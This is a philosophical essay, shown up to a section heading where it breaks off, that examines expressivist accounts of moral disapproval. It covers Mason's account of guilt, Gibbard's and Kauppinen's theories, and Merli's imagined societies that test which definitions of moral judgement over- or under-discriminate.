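Against the first assumption, Mason describes Tony, whose fear accurately represents something as mildly dangerous, but who can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away. His fear seems out of proportion although it is accurate, so whether an emotion fits must depend partly on what it moves a person to do. Justin D'Arms has suggested, in defence of the assumption, that the strength of Tony's fear could be part of how it represents the degree of danger, which would make the fear inaccurate. Mason replies that someone may still resent a minor offence thirty years later and see it as just as serious, though it occupies her much less. The strength of an emotion can therefore change while what it represents stays the same.

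Against the second assumption, Mason allows that indignation may have some evaluative content but denies that it has to be moral. He relies on the emotion's goal, which is to get the offender to feel guilty and make amends. This helps only if he can explain "making amends" without defining it as righting a wrong. He explains it by the damage people are trying to repair. Someone who violates a standard without an excuse sends the message that the standard is unimportant, and often that the people she has harmed are too. She also loses their trust. When she apologises and offers compensation out of guilt, she withdraws the message and gives them some reason to trust her again.

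In Dana's case, colleagues have learned that they can't rely on her figures and that she cares little about the months they wasted on them. Retracting the paper and apologising would begin to repair both kinds of damage. This describes what Wendy wants from Dana without using a moral term, but it may not pick out guilt precisely enough. A guest who spills wine on a carpet when someone bumps into her may want to apologise and pay for the cleaning, and feel bad until she does, without thinking she did anything wrong. Anyone who explains guilt as the urge to make amends still has to say when guilt is fitting.

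### Reasons for wanting to feel guilty

Kauppinen uses the example of Bill Clinton, after his affair with Monica Lewinsky became public, to show that a person can endorse feeling guilty without thinking that he did wrong. Out of concern for his family's feelings, Clinton might have thought it appropriate to feel guilty, so that he could express sincere contrition and mend things. He might still have considered the affair a harmless fling whose importance the investigators and the press had exaggerated. Björnsson and McPherson give a more general case, in which someone plans to resent an innocent person, and to feel guilty if in that person's place, because these feelings would have good consequences.

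Kauppinen thinks Schroeder's proposal has the same problem. Fay, for example, might be for blaming people who fabricate data because a public show of blame would reassure the laboratory's funders. She need not think fabrication is wrong.

Philosophers call considerations like these reasons of the wrong kind. The standard reply is that they are reasons for wanting to have the emotion, not reasons for the emotion itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dictator who will kill a hundred people unless I admire him. His threat is an excellent reason to try to admire him, but I cannot admire him in direct response to it, the way I might admire someone for her courage. Gibbard takes this view, and Darwall reports that Gibbard also applies it to belief, holding that the benefits of believing something are reasons to want the belief, while only evidence is a reason to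 believe it.

On this reply, Clinton accepts a norm for wanting to feel guilty rather than a norm for feeling guilty. He might try to produce the feeling by dwelling on his wife's humiliation. If her humiliation then made him feel guilty, and he accepted that it should, he would be close to thinking that the affair was wrong. Fay doesn't need real blame, since a convincing imitation would reassure the funders just as well. But the reply suits Gibbard's theory better than Schroeder's. Gibbard already speaks of feelings as warranted. In Schroeder's theory, a person can be *for* something because of its benefits, so he would have to say more about what being for blaming involves.

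The reply fails for another of Kauppinen's cases, which he takes from D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson. Parents dismiss their foreign housekeeper because his presence makes the children unhappy. D'Arms and Jacobson say it makes sense to feel guilty about this, and doubly so for having pandered to the children's naive bigotry. Kauppinen adds that a parent might still think the dismissal was right, all things considered. The parent would feel guilty because of what he had done to the housekeeper, and nobody is recommending the guilt for its benefits.

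Howard Nye (2022) discusses a similar case of theirs, about a son who has to put his mother in a nursing home although she dreads it. Nye thinks the son should feel compunction, a hesitation or unease about what he is doing. He distinguishes compunction from the feeling that one just can't do something, which he connects with wrongness. One could likewise say that the parent who dismisses the housekeeper should feel compunction beforehand and sorrow afterwards, but not guilt. Or guilt may be warranted for part of what he did, such as giving in to bigotry, and he may think that part wrong.

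These answers are plausible but less secure than the answer about Clinton, because compunction and guilt are hard to tell apart in practice. Mason's account of guilt offers some help. If the parent thinks he must make amends to the housekeeper, he probably thinks he has wronged him. If he thinks he owes the housekeeper nothing, "guilt" may be the wrong name for his discomfort.

### Saying when guilt fits

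An expressivist can exclude Clinton by saying that only endorsements of *fitting* guilt count as wrongness-judgements. She cannot then say that guilt is fitting when one has done wrong, since that would make the account circular again. She could say instead that the relevant reasons for guilt are those it can respond to directly. This uses no moral concept, but it doesn't exclude the card player, whose guilt is a direct response to the game. The expressivist must add that the person accepts a norm calling for guilt in response to such reasons. This excludes both cases, because the card player accepts no such norm and Clinton accepts only a norm for trying to feel guilty.

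Simon Blackburn offers a different restriction in *Assessing Feelings* (2022). He thinks the right reasons for a verdict are the features of a thing that people can offer one another when they set aside private interests and try to reach a judgement together. A tyrant who rewards people for admiring her as a mother has not shown them any quality that makes her a good mother. Similarly, Fay's colleagues learn nothing about the act of fabricating data from her worry about the funders. Blackburn applies this idea to judgements of taste as well as moral judgements, so it cannot distinguish the two by itself.

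In Gibbard's and Darwall's accounts, warrant is a general notion that applies to many attitudes. The desirable is what there is reason to desire, and the credible is what there is reason to believe. An expressivist can therefore use the idea of warranted guilt without using a moral concept, provided that she can explain judgments of warrant as non-cognitive attitudes, as Gibbard does, and identify guilt without mentioning wrongness. It is less clear that she can meet the second condition, and she would need something like Mason's account to do so.

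Even then, odd cases remain, such as Gibbard's example of a woman who thinks counting beans warrants guilt and resentment, and not because these feelings would be useful. Björnsson and McPherson suggest that she might find bean-counting reprehensible in itself but not morally wrong. But her attitude is so hard to understand that people's opinions about what to call it are weak evidence against Gibbard.

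### Wrong acts and excused agents

A person can do something wrong and not be to blame. Suppose Dana invented her data while badly confused by a new medicine. Wendy can think that the fabrication was wrong and also that it would be a mistake to be angry with Dana or to expect her to feel guilty. On the simple version of Gibbard's theory, Wendy would have to withdraw one of these judgements.

Gibbard's full definition, which Björnsson and McPherson quote, allows for such cases. An act is wrong if it violates standards that an agent would be to blame for violating in a normal frame of mind and from a lack of substantial motivation to keep to them. When Wendy thinks that fabricating data is wrong, she is thinking about how to respond to people who do it from lack of concern, and Dana was not one of them. Darwall puts the same idea more briefly by saying that a wrong act is of a kind that is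 blameworthy if done without excuse.

The word "excuse" could bring back the circularity. An excuse shows that the agent was not to blame for a wrong act, whereas a justification shows that the act was not wrong. An expressivist who used that distinction to explain wrongness would be relying on the concept she set out to explain. Gibbard's wording avoids this problem because it refers only to the agent's frame of mind and motives. Darwall's remarks about blame suggest another solution. He thinks that one cannot coherently blame someone while accepting that she had sufficient reason to act as she did. A justification would then be a sufficient reason for the act, and an excuse would clear the agent without supplying such a reason, as Dana's medicine does.

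The condition about excuses also helps explain how a vegetarian can think that eating meat is wrong but feel no hostility to people who disagree. She can hold that guilt would be warranted if she ate meat, but that others have an excuse because they sincerely see nothing wrong with it. People can also decide not to blame someone who deserves it. In Darwall's example, someone gives up blame out of love, which does not imply that the offender was innocent.

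### Morality without guilt

Some people who think acts can be wrong reject blame altogether. Björnsson and McPherson mention Gilbert Harman and Derek Parfit, who have both denied that guilt and resentment are appropriate responses to wrongdoing. Mason adds two religious writers who rejected anger, the Indian Buddhist Śāntideva and the Christian monk John Cassian. If thinking an act wrong consists in endorsing guilt and anger, these people apparently think nothing is wrong. A link to blame would then over-discriminate by excluding people who are plainly making moral judgements.

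Mason replies that Śāntideva, Cassian and Harman may be rejecting different emotions from the ones he has in mind. Śāntideva and Cassian describe anger as a desire to lash out and make the other person suffer, whereas resentment, as Mason understands it, aims at getting an offender to make amends. The guilt that Harman rejects involves painful humiliation and self-punishment. The people Harman considers admirable still regret their moral mistakes, apologise, try to make amends and promise not to repeat them. Mason suggests that this regret may simply be guilt as he understands it.

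This is convincing about anger, since many people who condemn revenge still expect offenders to apologise. It is less convincing about Harman, who says that good people can make amends without feeling guilty. If any regret that leads to amends counts as guilt, Harman has not rejected guilt, but only because "guilt" no longer refers to a particular emotion. Mason also answers that Harman overlooks how much guilt contributes to making amends and so misunderstands how we should use the concept of wrongness. Mason can say this because his analysis is partly a proposal about which concept is worth having. An expressivist who wants to describe Harman's actual state of mind needs a different answer.

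Björnsson and McPherson suggest a reply on Gibbard's behalf. Harman and the others live among people who do connect wrongness with guilt and resentment, and they intend to discuss the same subject as those people. This intention might make their judgements count as moral. But the reply cannot explain how judgements could count as moral in a whole society that has always used shame and contempt in place of guilt and resentment.

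Gibbard's account may also count too many attitudes as moral disapproval. Bob, the furious bingo player, thinks that people who beat him should feel guilty. Kauppinen objects that Gibbard's theory lets someone count as moralising even if he accepts norms for guilt purely because of uncorrected gut reactions. Gibbard could reply that Bob does not endorse guilt from the impartial standpoint that the theory requires. In that case, Bob's attitude is not moral disapproval because he never considers a game from the winner's side before deciding who should feel guilty.

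## Whether the way an attitude is formed makes it moral

Kauppinen thinks that the way Bob's outrage arises keeps it from being moral disapproval. On this view, Wendy's attitude could feel the same as Bob's and lead to the same actions, but still differ in kind because she came to have it differently. Sunburn is also classified by its cause. Skin reddened by hot water may look and hurt the same, but it isn't sunburned.

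Kauppinen begins with the claim that an attitude is moral only if it characteristically results from a process of moral judging. This claim would be circular if the process could only be described as the forming of moral attitudes. Miller briefly considered defining moral attitudes by how they are formed, but dismissed the idea because he assumed that any such definition had to be circular in this way. Kauppinen tries to show that it doesn't, by describing the process in non-moral terms that he takes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith.

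### Hume's and Smith's impartial standpoint

Hume explained moral approval by sympathy, by which he meant the tendency to take on other people's feelings. Most writers now call this empathy. A kind man's character pleases us because we share the pleasure he gives to others. Hume saw that sympathy alone could not explain approval. We sympathise more with our friends and countrymen than with strangers, but we approve of the same qualities in China as in England. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we also think well of a generous person who is in prison and can't help anybody.

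Hume thought that people learn to correct their sympathy by judging from a "common point of view", setting aside their own interests and attending to how a person's character tends to affect the people around him. They do this because, if they all judged from their own positions, they would constantly contradict one another, and would contradict themselves whenever their circumstances changed. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, objects that a politician's cronies may be delighted with him without the rest of us thinking him virtuous. We also consider people's motives when we judge them morally.

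Smith's version takes account of motives. In his sense, we sympathise with someone when we imagine ourselves in their situation and find that we would react as they do. This alone does not make approval moral, since we can sympathise in the same way with a shrewd investment or a choice of wine. Smith therefore connected blame to the resentment of the people an act affects. An agent seems to deserve punishment if every impartial spectator would share that resentment.

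Smith's impartial spectator enters each person's situation "not as ourselves, but impartially, as any one of us", in a phrase of Stephen Darwall's that Kauppinen quotes. The word "spectator" is misleading, because this judge does not look on from a distance and add up everyone's gains and losses. Kauppinen suggests "impartial participant" as a better name.

### Moving House

Kauppinen explains the process with a case he calls Moving House. When John recently moved to a new apartment, his friend Paul carried his things and dragged his new television up the stairs. Now Paul is moving and asks John to return the favour. John has nothing important to do, but he refuses because he would rather stay home and watch the television.

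Most people who hear this disapprove of John, although his behaviour costs them nothing. Sharing Paul's disappointment does not explain their disapproval. If Paul had never helped John and hardly knew him, they might feel sorry for Paul and still think he had no right to complain. If Paul were so good-natured that he shrugged off the refusal, they might disapprove of John anyway. According to Kauppinen, a person who judges John characteristically does the following:

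1. She takes the facts as they would look to an informed person in Paul's place. If Paul wrongly believes that John has hurt his back, she ignores this belief.
2. She removes her own biases as far as she can, such as her fondness for John or her bad mood.
3. She imagines how an impartial person in Paul's place would react. The result is a kind of imagined anger, which feels like anger but does not move her to act as real anger would.
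4. The imagined anger makes her indignant with John, and this indignation is her moral disapproval.

Kauppinen takes this model from simulation theory in cognitive science, which holds that people work out what others think and feel by running their own mental processes on imagined inputs. Sometimes they also have to imagine having the other person's sensibilities. A parent who wonders whether a child will find *The Fellowship of the Ring* frightening has to imagine seeing the monsters with a child's sensibilities. Someone making a moral judgment imagines having the sensibilities of an impartial person, who still has emotions and will be angry with someone who hits a crying baby.

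People learn to correct their reactions by disagreeing with others. Suppose George and Ringo hear the story about John and laugh. The woman who frowned at it now has reason to wonder whether her anger is peculiar to her, and they have reason to wonder about their amusement. She may also find that in John's place she would have refused too, and that in Paul's place she would have been as angry as he was. If correcting for her own peculiarities does not settle the matter, she might conclude that John's act was wrong but that he is not to blame.

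Kauppinen avoids circularity by starting with anger rather than resentment. Resenting someone may already involve thinking that he did wrong, whereas even people who make no moral judgement can be angry. He avoids cognitivism by denying that the judge has to believe anything about impartial people. Her imagined anger causes her disapproval, and to think John's act wrong is to disapprove of it. When she disagrees with George, they therefore disagree in attitude, and a survey of impartial people's reactions would not settle their dispute.

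### The laboratory and the opera house

Wendy can imagine spending months on work that depends on Dana's figures and then learning that Dana made them up. Anyone in that position would be angry, and imagining it makes Wendy disapprove of Dana. Fay's fear comes from thinking about her own job, and Greg's displeasure from looking at the graphs. Neither has put themselves in the place of the people Dana deceived.

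Kauppinen thinks his account answers both of Miller's arguments. It does not count the woman's hatred of Wagner's music as moral disapproval, because she hates the music on hearing it and not after imagining anybody's anger. She could come to disapprove of an opera morally, for instance by imagining the resentment of people whose faith it mocks, and Kauppinen would welcome this result. The account also explains why moral judges want agreement. Someone who expects any impartial person to share Paul's anger will feel out of sympathy with people who don't, and on Smith's view, to be out of sympathy is to disapprove. The account also does not count Clinton's endorsement of guilt as moral if he endorses it only because he has imagined how his family would react to his showing or not showing it. In that case he has not imagined how an impartial person would react to the affair.

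However, the right history is not enough to make an attitude moral. A woman may hear about a guest who arrived two hours late for dinner, imagine how any host would feel, and so become annoyed with him, but still think he was merely rude. Kauppinen can allow for this because he believes that the right history and the right functional role are each necessary and are sufficient only together. The attitude must also have the authority he finds in moral judgements, and the woman may not think that punctuality at dinner has that authority.

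### Disgust and acts without victims

Some people condemn acts that harm no one. In a standard example from psychology, a man masturbates with a dead chicken, and many people call this wrong although nobody is there to be angry. Kauppinen replies that in such cases the person judging imagines how an impartial onlooker would react. If the act affects an animal, whose reactions people may be unable to simulate, then on his view the person judging imagines how a trustee who looks after the animal's interests would react.

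The onlooker may react with disgust, which Kauppinen has to distinguish from disgust at spoiled food. He calls disgust repugnance when the person who feels it regards it as more than a fact about himself and expects every normal person to share it. But people can find rotting flesh repugnant without disapproving of anyone, so he adds that moral repugnance must be a reaction to the quality of somebody's will. A liberal may find the act with the chicken repugnant but not wrong, since it harms nobody. A conservative who also finds the "unnatural" desire behind the act repugnant morally disapproves of it.

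The extended thesis is that an attitude is moral only if it characteristically results from simulating how an unbiased and informed participant would react non-morally, for example with anger, gratitude or reactive disgust. The person judging must be disposed to take this participant's advice on the topic. The participant is in the position of the people the act affects or, if it directly affects nobody, in the position of a spectator or trustee.

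Kauppinen rejected a suggestion that the judge should imagine the reactions of people she admires, because she may admire someone only as an athlete. To exclude such people, he would have to specify *moral* admiration. His own phrase about advice would raise the same difficulty if "the topic" meant morality. He can avoid this if he means advice about practical choices in general, as he does in an earlier formulation. But a bigot can then take advice only from people who share his disgust, and may never have to correct that disgust. Kauppinen accepts that such a man is moralizing, provided he is disposed to treat his first reactions as open to correction for bias and ignorance. He also concedes that disgust may be too contagious for anyone to keep it out of the simulation.

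### Bob, Sarah and Jane

People do not seem to do this much imaginative work before making most moral judgements. Kauppinen grants this but says that the process is characteristic of moral disapproval even if it is not usual. The judgements people make without it depend on judgements they make with it. Someone could in principle always reach moral disapproval through impartial sympathy, but nobody could always reach it through gut reaction.

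He tests this claim by comparing Bob with two people who moralize badly. Sarah believes that everyone ought to do whatever benefits her most. She tries to imagine other people's perspectives and knows that self-interest can distort judgement, but she is convinced that any impartial spectator would take her side. Jane is rash, and when she sees a politician mocked on television, she decides at once that he is evil. But she can consider other people's perspectives when something important depends on her opinion, and she accepts that she should reconsider a snap judgement if someone challenges it. Kauppinen counts both women as making moral judgements, and suspects that most people are a lot like Jane. Bob never makes this effort and sees no need to, so he only "schmoralizes".

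The refined thesis states what the attitudes of Sarah and Jane have in common. A particular attitude of disapproval is moral only if it meets one of two conditions:

- It results from the process of impartial simulation.
- It belongs to a functional type, meaning a group of attitudes that play the same part in the person's psychology, and she has attitudes of this type, with the features they have, because she at least occasionally goes through the process or because she emulates others who do.

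Jane's snap judgements meet the second condition. She treats her disapproval as authoritative because she sometimes forms it by impartial sympathy, and her hasty disapproval gets its authority from those cases.

The comparison with Bob less clearly supports a thesis about history. Kauppinen stipulates that Bob's state is functionally indistinguishable from moral disapproval. But Jane and Bob are now disposed to behave differently, since Jane reconsiders when someone tells her that she has ignored another person's side, and Bob does not. A woman who has lived only among people just like herself might never have had to take anyone else's side, but be disposed to do so as soon as somebody challenged her. If she did not learn her attitudes from others, the refined thesis implies that her disapproval is not moral until the first challenge comes. It seems more natural to say that she was making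 moral judgements all along. The relevant difference may therefore be that Bob is not ready to correct himself, and an expressivist could require this readiness without requiring any particular past.

### Rules, autism and the emulation clause

People often make moral judgments by applying rules. Someone who accepts that embezzlement is wrong can condemn a new case of it without imagining anyone's anger. Sometimes a rule overrides sympathy, as when justice requires a judge to award an estate to a rich fool he dislikes rather than to a poor, sensible friend. Kauppinen replies, following Smith, that people arrive at such rules by generalising from cases in which they did sympathise. They rely on the rules afterwards because sympathy takes time and self-love distorts it.

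The clause about emulation covers people who have never gone through the process themselves. Kauppinen adds it because some autistic people find it hard to imagine other people's points of view but are conscientious and readily tell moral rules from conventions. He compares them to colour-blind people, who can call a tomato red by relying on people with normal colour vision. On his view, an autistic person may likewise rely on others to know when guilt is appropriate, and her disapproval is moral because it belongs to a practice that others sustain through sympathy.

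His original discussion describes autistic people too uniformly, and he makes an exception of the animal scientist Temple Grandin, whose judgements seem to be her own. Kauppinen (2016), in *Empathy and Moral Judgment*, is more cautious. He reports that many researchers think autistic people share others' feelings even when they struggle to work out what others think. He also cites experiments in which autistic participants distinguished moral violations from conventional ones, but did not distinguish moral violations from disgusting ones as other participants did. In other experiments, they judged unintended harms as bad as deliberate ones. He calls the evidence controversial. Even if these differences are real, they concern how well people judge, and a person who judges accidents harshly is still making a moral judgement.

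The emulation clause also makes it harder to exclude Bob. He presumably learned words like "vicious" and "depraved" from people who sometimes took an impartial view, and perhaps he copied their indignation too. If copying is enough, his outrage at the bingo winner may satisfy the refined thesis. Kauppinen could answer that emulation requires deference. The colour-blind man changes his mind when others tell him that the tomato is green, but Bob would not change his even if everyone told him that the winner had done nothing wrong. This answer is reasonable, but it again depends on whether Bob is now willing to accept correction.

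### Children and the unfeeling Kantian

Small children cannot manage the whole process, though in experiments they treat hurting someone as wrong whatever an authority says. Kauppinen originally denied that their judgements are moral and called the children moralizers in training. He argued that they may not feel guilt until about age seven, pay little attention to the intentions behind a punishment, and do not distinguish between what feels bad and what is bad. His claim about guilt is doubtful, since researchers have observed tension in toddlers after a mishap. Children also learn their disapproval from parents who sometimes sympathise impartially, so their judgements seem to count as moral under the emulation clause. Kauppinen therefore has to exclude them on the ground that morality lacks its full authority for children.

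He later took a milder view, saying only, in his 2013 chapter, that the moral judgements children make without being taught will be defective. He adds that children show empathic anger very early, and cites a 17-month-old boy who hit a doctor for giving another child an injection.

The unfeeling Kantian is harder to accommodate. She is cold by temperament and indifferent to suffering, but she concludes by reasoning alone that it is wrong to break a promise, perhaps because she could not will that everyone break theirs. She neither generalised from cases of sympathy nor copied anyone who had. Kauppinen offers two replies. One is that she too is only schmoralizing, because she avoids inconsistency for its own sake and has missed the point of morality, which is to help people cooperate and live happily together. The other is that her conclusion has authority for her only because she already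 sympathises, without noticing it, with people whom others use as mere means.

If Kauppinen gives the first reply, his definition takes sides in a dispute about morality. Kantians think that respect for rational agents is the point of morality, and a definition of moral disapproval should allow them to hold that view even if they are mistaken. The second reply is a guess about her psychology, and the example stipulates that the guess is false. Kauppinen gives the same two replies about believers who follow God's commands, so he has the same trouble with Alston's believer. He admits that both replies lead into wider debates about practical reason, which he does not try to settle.

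### A society that weighs preferences

Björnsson and McPherson object by imagining a society whose members are much like us, but who typically form the counterparts of our wrongness-judgements in the way R. M. Hare recommended in his later work. These people identify with each person involved and weigh everyone's preferences, without simulating anybody's emotions. Once they reach a verdict, they are averse to the act and disposed to anger or guilt, and they use the word "wrong" much as we do.

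It seems that we could agree or disagree with these people about whether an act is wrong. According to Kauppinen's thesis we could not, because their attitudes have the wrong history. The thesis therefore counts too few attitudes as moral. The emulation clause does not help, since nobody in the society simulates emotions and there is no one suitable to emulate.

Kauppinen could deny that the members make moral judgements, as he might with the Kantian, but this is even less plausible when a whole society argues about promises and cruelty much as we do. He could also say that they must be simulating emotions without realising it, since anyone who vividly imagines wanting Paul's furniture moved will probably imagine being angry when John refuses. But the members could attend only to how much each person wants something. They might then excuse John if he wanted to watch television more than Paul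 wanted help. That verdict would be odd, but anyone who rejected it would be disagreeing with them about what John ought to do for his friend, which is a moral question.

Kauppinen could give a better answer by describing the process more broadly. In his discussion of reasons, he writes of "objectivity-conducive" processes and treats moral simulation as one kind. He could say that moral disapproval characteristically results from any process in which a person sets aside her own position and impartially considers those the act affects. This description would cover the preference-weighers and probably the Kantian, and still exclude Bob.

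Björnsson and McPherson predict that a looser thesis will admit attitudes that are not moral. A town planner may weigh all the residents' preferences impartially and come to oppose a site for a bus stop, without thinking it would be wrong to build there. Kauppinen can exclude her with his other condition, on the attitude's functional role, because she is not disposed to blame anyone and does not think her verdict has moral authority. But then it is mostly the functional role that distinguishes moral disapproval from other attitudes, and the broader process mainly excludes people like Bob. It is also unclear how the broader description would apply to a believer who consults only scripture.

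### History as an explanation

In his later work, Kauppinen uses impartial sympathy mainly to explain why people have the moral norms they do. His 2013 chapter presents a two-stage theory. First, in small, simple cases, people correct their sympathy more or less successfully and so come to think that certain kinds of act are wrong. They then apply these principles to new cases, or learn them from parents and others, without sympathising each time. He limits the theory to judgements about what people owe one another and sets aside the condemnation of harmless acts that offend religious feeling, which he had earlier tried to include.

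Kauppinen answers several objections from the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Prinz points out that nobody can empathise with every victim of a famine, and that it may be unclear who suffers from tax evasion. Kauppinen says that people apply principles in such cases. Prinz also asks how empathy could explain a victim's judgement that someone has wronged her. Kauppinen replies that the victim's disapproval is moral if she would also disapprove of anyone else being treated the same way. Another of Prinz's objections is that people rarely adopt an impartial point of view.

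An experiment that Kauppinen cites gives a partial answer. Eran Halperin and colleagues showed Israeli participants a presentation designed to make them angry with Palestinians, and asked some of them to respond as scientists would, in a detached and analytical way. These participants reported less anger than the others and more support for conciliatory policies. In a follow-up about the Palestinian bid for United Nations membership, the effect was still present five months later. People can evidently regulate group anger when asked. But the researchers did not ask for moral judgements, and being detached like a scientist is different from impartially imagining oneself on the other side.

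By 2016 Kauppinen found it "hardly credible" that every moral judgement comes from corrected empathy, and wrote that empathy may not even be necessary for telling moral norms from others. In *What is sentimentalism?* (2019) he also granted that many claims about the causal influence of emotion on moral judgement are overblown. But he has not accepted that any strong feeling is enough for a moral judgement. In *Sentimentalism* (2012) he argues that quick flashes of emotion cannot explain the authority of moral judgements, and he criticises the psychologist Jonathan Haidt for writing about moral judgement and dislike as if there were no difference to explain.

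The 2013 chapter also describes moral disapproval without mentioning how it forms. Kauppinen writes there that a moral sentiment combines a disposition to praise or blame with an expectation that everyone share that disposition, whatever any authority says. The preference-weighing society could easily satisfy this description, since its members are disposed to feel anger and guilt, and they argue with people who disagree. But Bob also satisfies it, since he wants everyone to share his outrage.

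## Why every precise definition seems to exclude real moral judges

Kauppinen's historical definition excludes a society that weighs preferences, while his looser description of a moral sentiment includes Bob. Merli (2008), in *Expressivism and the Limits of Moral Disagreement*, argues that all expressivists risk making one of these mistakes. If they don't say exactly which attitude a moral judgement involves, they can't distinguish moral judgements from other assessments, such as judgements of taste. If they do specify an attitude, Merli can describe people who lack it but still seem to disagree with us about morality.

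The second mistake matters because a definition should not settle moral disputes by excluding one side. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, while Kantians hold that some acts are wrong however good the results. As Björnsson and McPherson point out, people generally take the two to disagree about which acts are wrong. If a definition implied that one side was making no judgements about wrongness, that would count against the definition.

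### From the cannibals to Moral Twin Earth

Merli's method closely resembles an argument that expressivists use against cognitivists. That argument begins with R. M. Hare's story about the missionaries and the cannibals. As Plunkett (2013) explains, Hare infers that the two groups mean the same thing by their words of commendation because they genuinely disagree. Since they commend very different acts, Hare thought the shared meaning lay in commending.

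Some cognitivists reply that people can talk about the same thing while having very different beliefs about it. A medieval sailor and a modern chemist can both talk about water, though only the chemist knows that it is H2O, because the same liquid has shaped how each of them uses the word. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a theory of this kind for moral words. He thought that "good" refers to the property that regulates people's use of the word, and that this is the property of promoting human flourishing. If the same property regulated how the missionaries and the cannibals used their words for "good", the two groups would have conflicting beliefs about the same thing.

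Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who defend a form of expressivism, answered Boyd in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's story about a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is a compound other than H2O. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H2O" and a local answers "No, it isn't", each is right about the liquid he calls "water", and they are not disagreeing.

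Horgan and Timmons told a similar story about moral words. In *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), they criticise views such as the theory that "right" and "wrong" refer to whatever natural properties regulate our practices of praise and blame. Suppose that on Earth praise and blame depend on the results of acts, while on Moral Twin Earth they depend on certain duties, whatever the results. In both places people try to avoid what they call "wrong" and criticise others for doing it. Now suppose a scientist could get a good drug approved sooner, and save many lives, by inventing data. A visitor from Earth says that this would not be wrong, and a local says that it would. According to the theory, both could be speaking truly, like the two people talking about water.

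Horgan and Timmons think the visitor and the local would really disagree about morality, not just mean different things by "wrong". *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains that, on their view, a causal theory may be plausible for names and words like "water" but not for moral words. Expressivists add that "wrong" has the same practical role on both planets, and they think this role gives the word its meaning. The example is also harder to dismiss than Hare's. The two societies condemn mostly the same acts, so nobody can suggest that the local word really means something like "fierce".

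### Changing only the attitude

Horgan and Timmons keep the practical role of moral words fixed and change what the words respond to. Merli keeps everything else fixed and changes the attitude. His method amounts to the following procedure:

1. Take an expressivist's definition and find the attitude that it makes essential to thinking an act wrong.
2. Imagine a whole society whose word "wrong" works much as ours does. People use it to criticise one another, to decide what to do and to coordinate their behaviour. They apply it to roughly the same acts and argue about the same hard cases.
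3. Replace the essential attitude with a different one, and change nothing else.
4. Ask whether we would translate their word as "wrong", and whether we could agree or disagree with them about what is wrong.
5. If we could, the definition over-discriminates.
6. If the expressivist loosens the definition to include the society, check whether it now includes mere distaste or self-interest as well. If it doesn't, start again with the new definition.

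Merli called this "a sort of counterexample-generating algorithm" (quoted in Warren 2018, *Building bridges with words*). He thinks it works because many features affect whether we count a claim as moral, and we still count it as moral when any one of them is missing.

The procedure needs a whole society because expressivists can answer examples about individuals, such as the cynic, by pointing to the people around them. In a 1991 exchange with the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon, Simon Blackburn suggested identifying the attitude that gives moral words their public function and setting individual differences aside. But in Merli's imagined societies, a different attitude accompanies the public use of the word, so there are no normal judges for the others to follow.

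### A society of contempt and shame

Gibbard defines judging an act wrong as endorsing guilt and resentment. To apply the procedure, we therefore imagine a society much like ours in which people connect "wrong" with contempt and shame instead. When a scientist there invents data, her colleagues despise her, and if she comes to agree with them, she feels ashamed. People in this society argue, as we do, about whether a person may lie to protect a friend, and their conclusions affect what they do.

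It seems natural to translate their word as "wrong". If one of them told Wendy that there was nothing wrong with inventing data, she could contradict him without first asking how he feels about cheats. But suppose a member of this society says that a certain lie was wrong, and so endorses shame for it, while an Earthling says that it was not wrong, and so rejects guilt for it. One person could consistently endorse shame and reject guilt for the same lie, so on Gibbard's account the two speakers only seem to disagree.

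Merli disputes the claim that a link to guilt and resentment is part of the idea of wrongness. The link may still be important among human beings. Björnsson and McPherson admit that a society that relied on contempt and shame would probably differ from ours in other ways too. They reply that the society only has to be possible, not likely, and that guilt and resentment can play some part in it, as shame and contempt do in ours, as long as their connection with "wrong" is too loose to be essential.

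Treating his definition as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O, would not help Gibbard either. Putnam's story suggests that a liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst is not water if it is not H2O. If moral disapproval were the endorsement of guilt in the way that water is H2O, an attitude that played the same role through shame would not be moral disapproval, and the two societies would again be talking about different things.

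The intuition about this society is fairly firm, but it depends on how similar the society otherwise is to ours. Shame often makes people hide, whereas guilt moves them to make amends. Suppose that people there despised poverty and bad posture as they despised theft, and that a thief who felt ashamed thought only of avoiding his neighbours' eyes. "Disgraceful" might then be a better translation than "wrong". Merli's example works because people there otherwise use the word much as we use ours, including to argue about lies and broken promises.

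### A society that only prevents wrongs

An expressivist could replace guilt and resentment with the more general idea of sanction. Björnsson and McPherson consider the proposal that to think an act wrong is to plan to sanction people who do it. For example, we plan to resent them, the shame society plans to despise them, and a more calculating society might plan only to threaten or punish them. This proposal is close to Mill's remark linking wrongness with punishment.

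Björnsson and McPherson then imagine another society, whose members use "wrong" just as we do except that their judgements have no essential connection with sanctions. Members of this society plan to prevent the acts they call wrong, if they can. Someone who thinks it wrong to invent data decides not to invent any. If she sees a colleague about to do so, she may threaten him, but she usually thinks there are better methods, such as making him aware of what he is about to do or asking him whether people will still want to work with him if they cannot trust his figures. Other people's reluctance to work with him is not a sanction unless they mean to punish him or teach him a lesson.

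Björnsson and McPherson think we could translate this society's word as "wrong", and that its members merely disagree with us about how to deal with wrongdoers. If so, a person can think an act wrong without planning to sanction anyone. This example goes further than the example of the shame society, which only replaced one pair of hostile emotions with another.

This intuition is less firm. Much of our talk about wrongness concerns past acts, which can no longer be prevented. People in the imagined society can point out the consequences of what someone has just done, but perhaps only to keep him from doing it again. Suppose a cheat among them is dying and can never cheat again. If nobody thought he owed his victims even an apology, they might seem to see cheating only as a harm to prevent, like a flood, and to have no idea of wrongness.

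A defender of the proposal about sanctions could also say that telling a man to his face that he acted wrongly is a mild sanction, so any society that criticises people as we do has sanctions. But if every complaint counts as a sanction, Greg is sanctioning Dana when he complains about her graphs, and the proposal no longer distinguishes moral disapproval from aesthetic displeasure.

Björnsson and McPherson say, however, that we would tend to reject the translation if a society's word had no connection with any means of discouraging the acts. An expressivist might therefore propose that to think an act wrong is to plan to discourage it somehow. This proposal includes too much, because Fay, who is afraid of losing her job, also plans to discourage Dana. Even the narrower proposal about sanctions includes too much, since a town council may want to fine people for parking on the grass without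 thinking it morally wrong.

### Many emotions with a common origin

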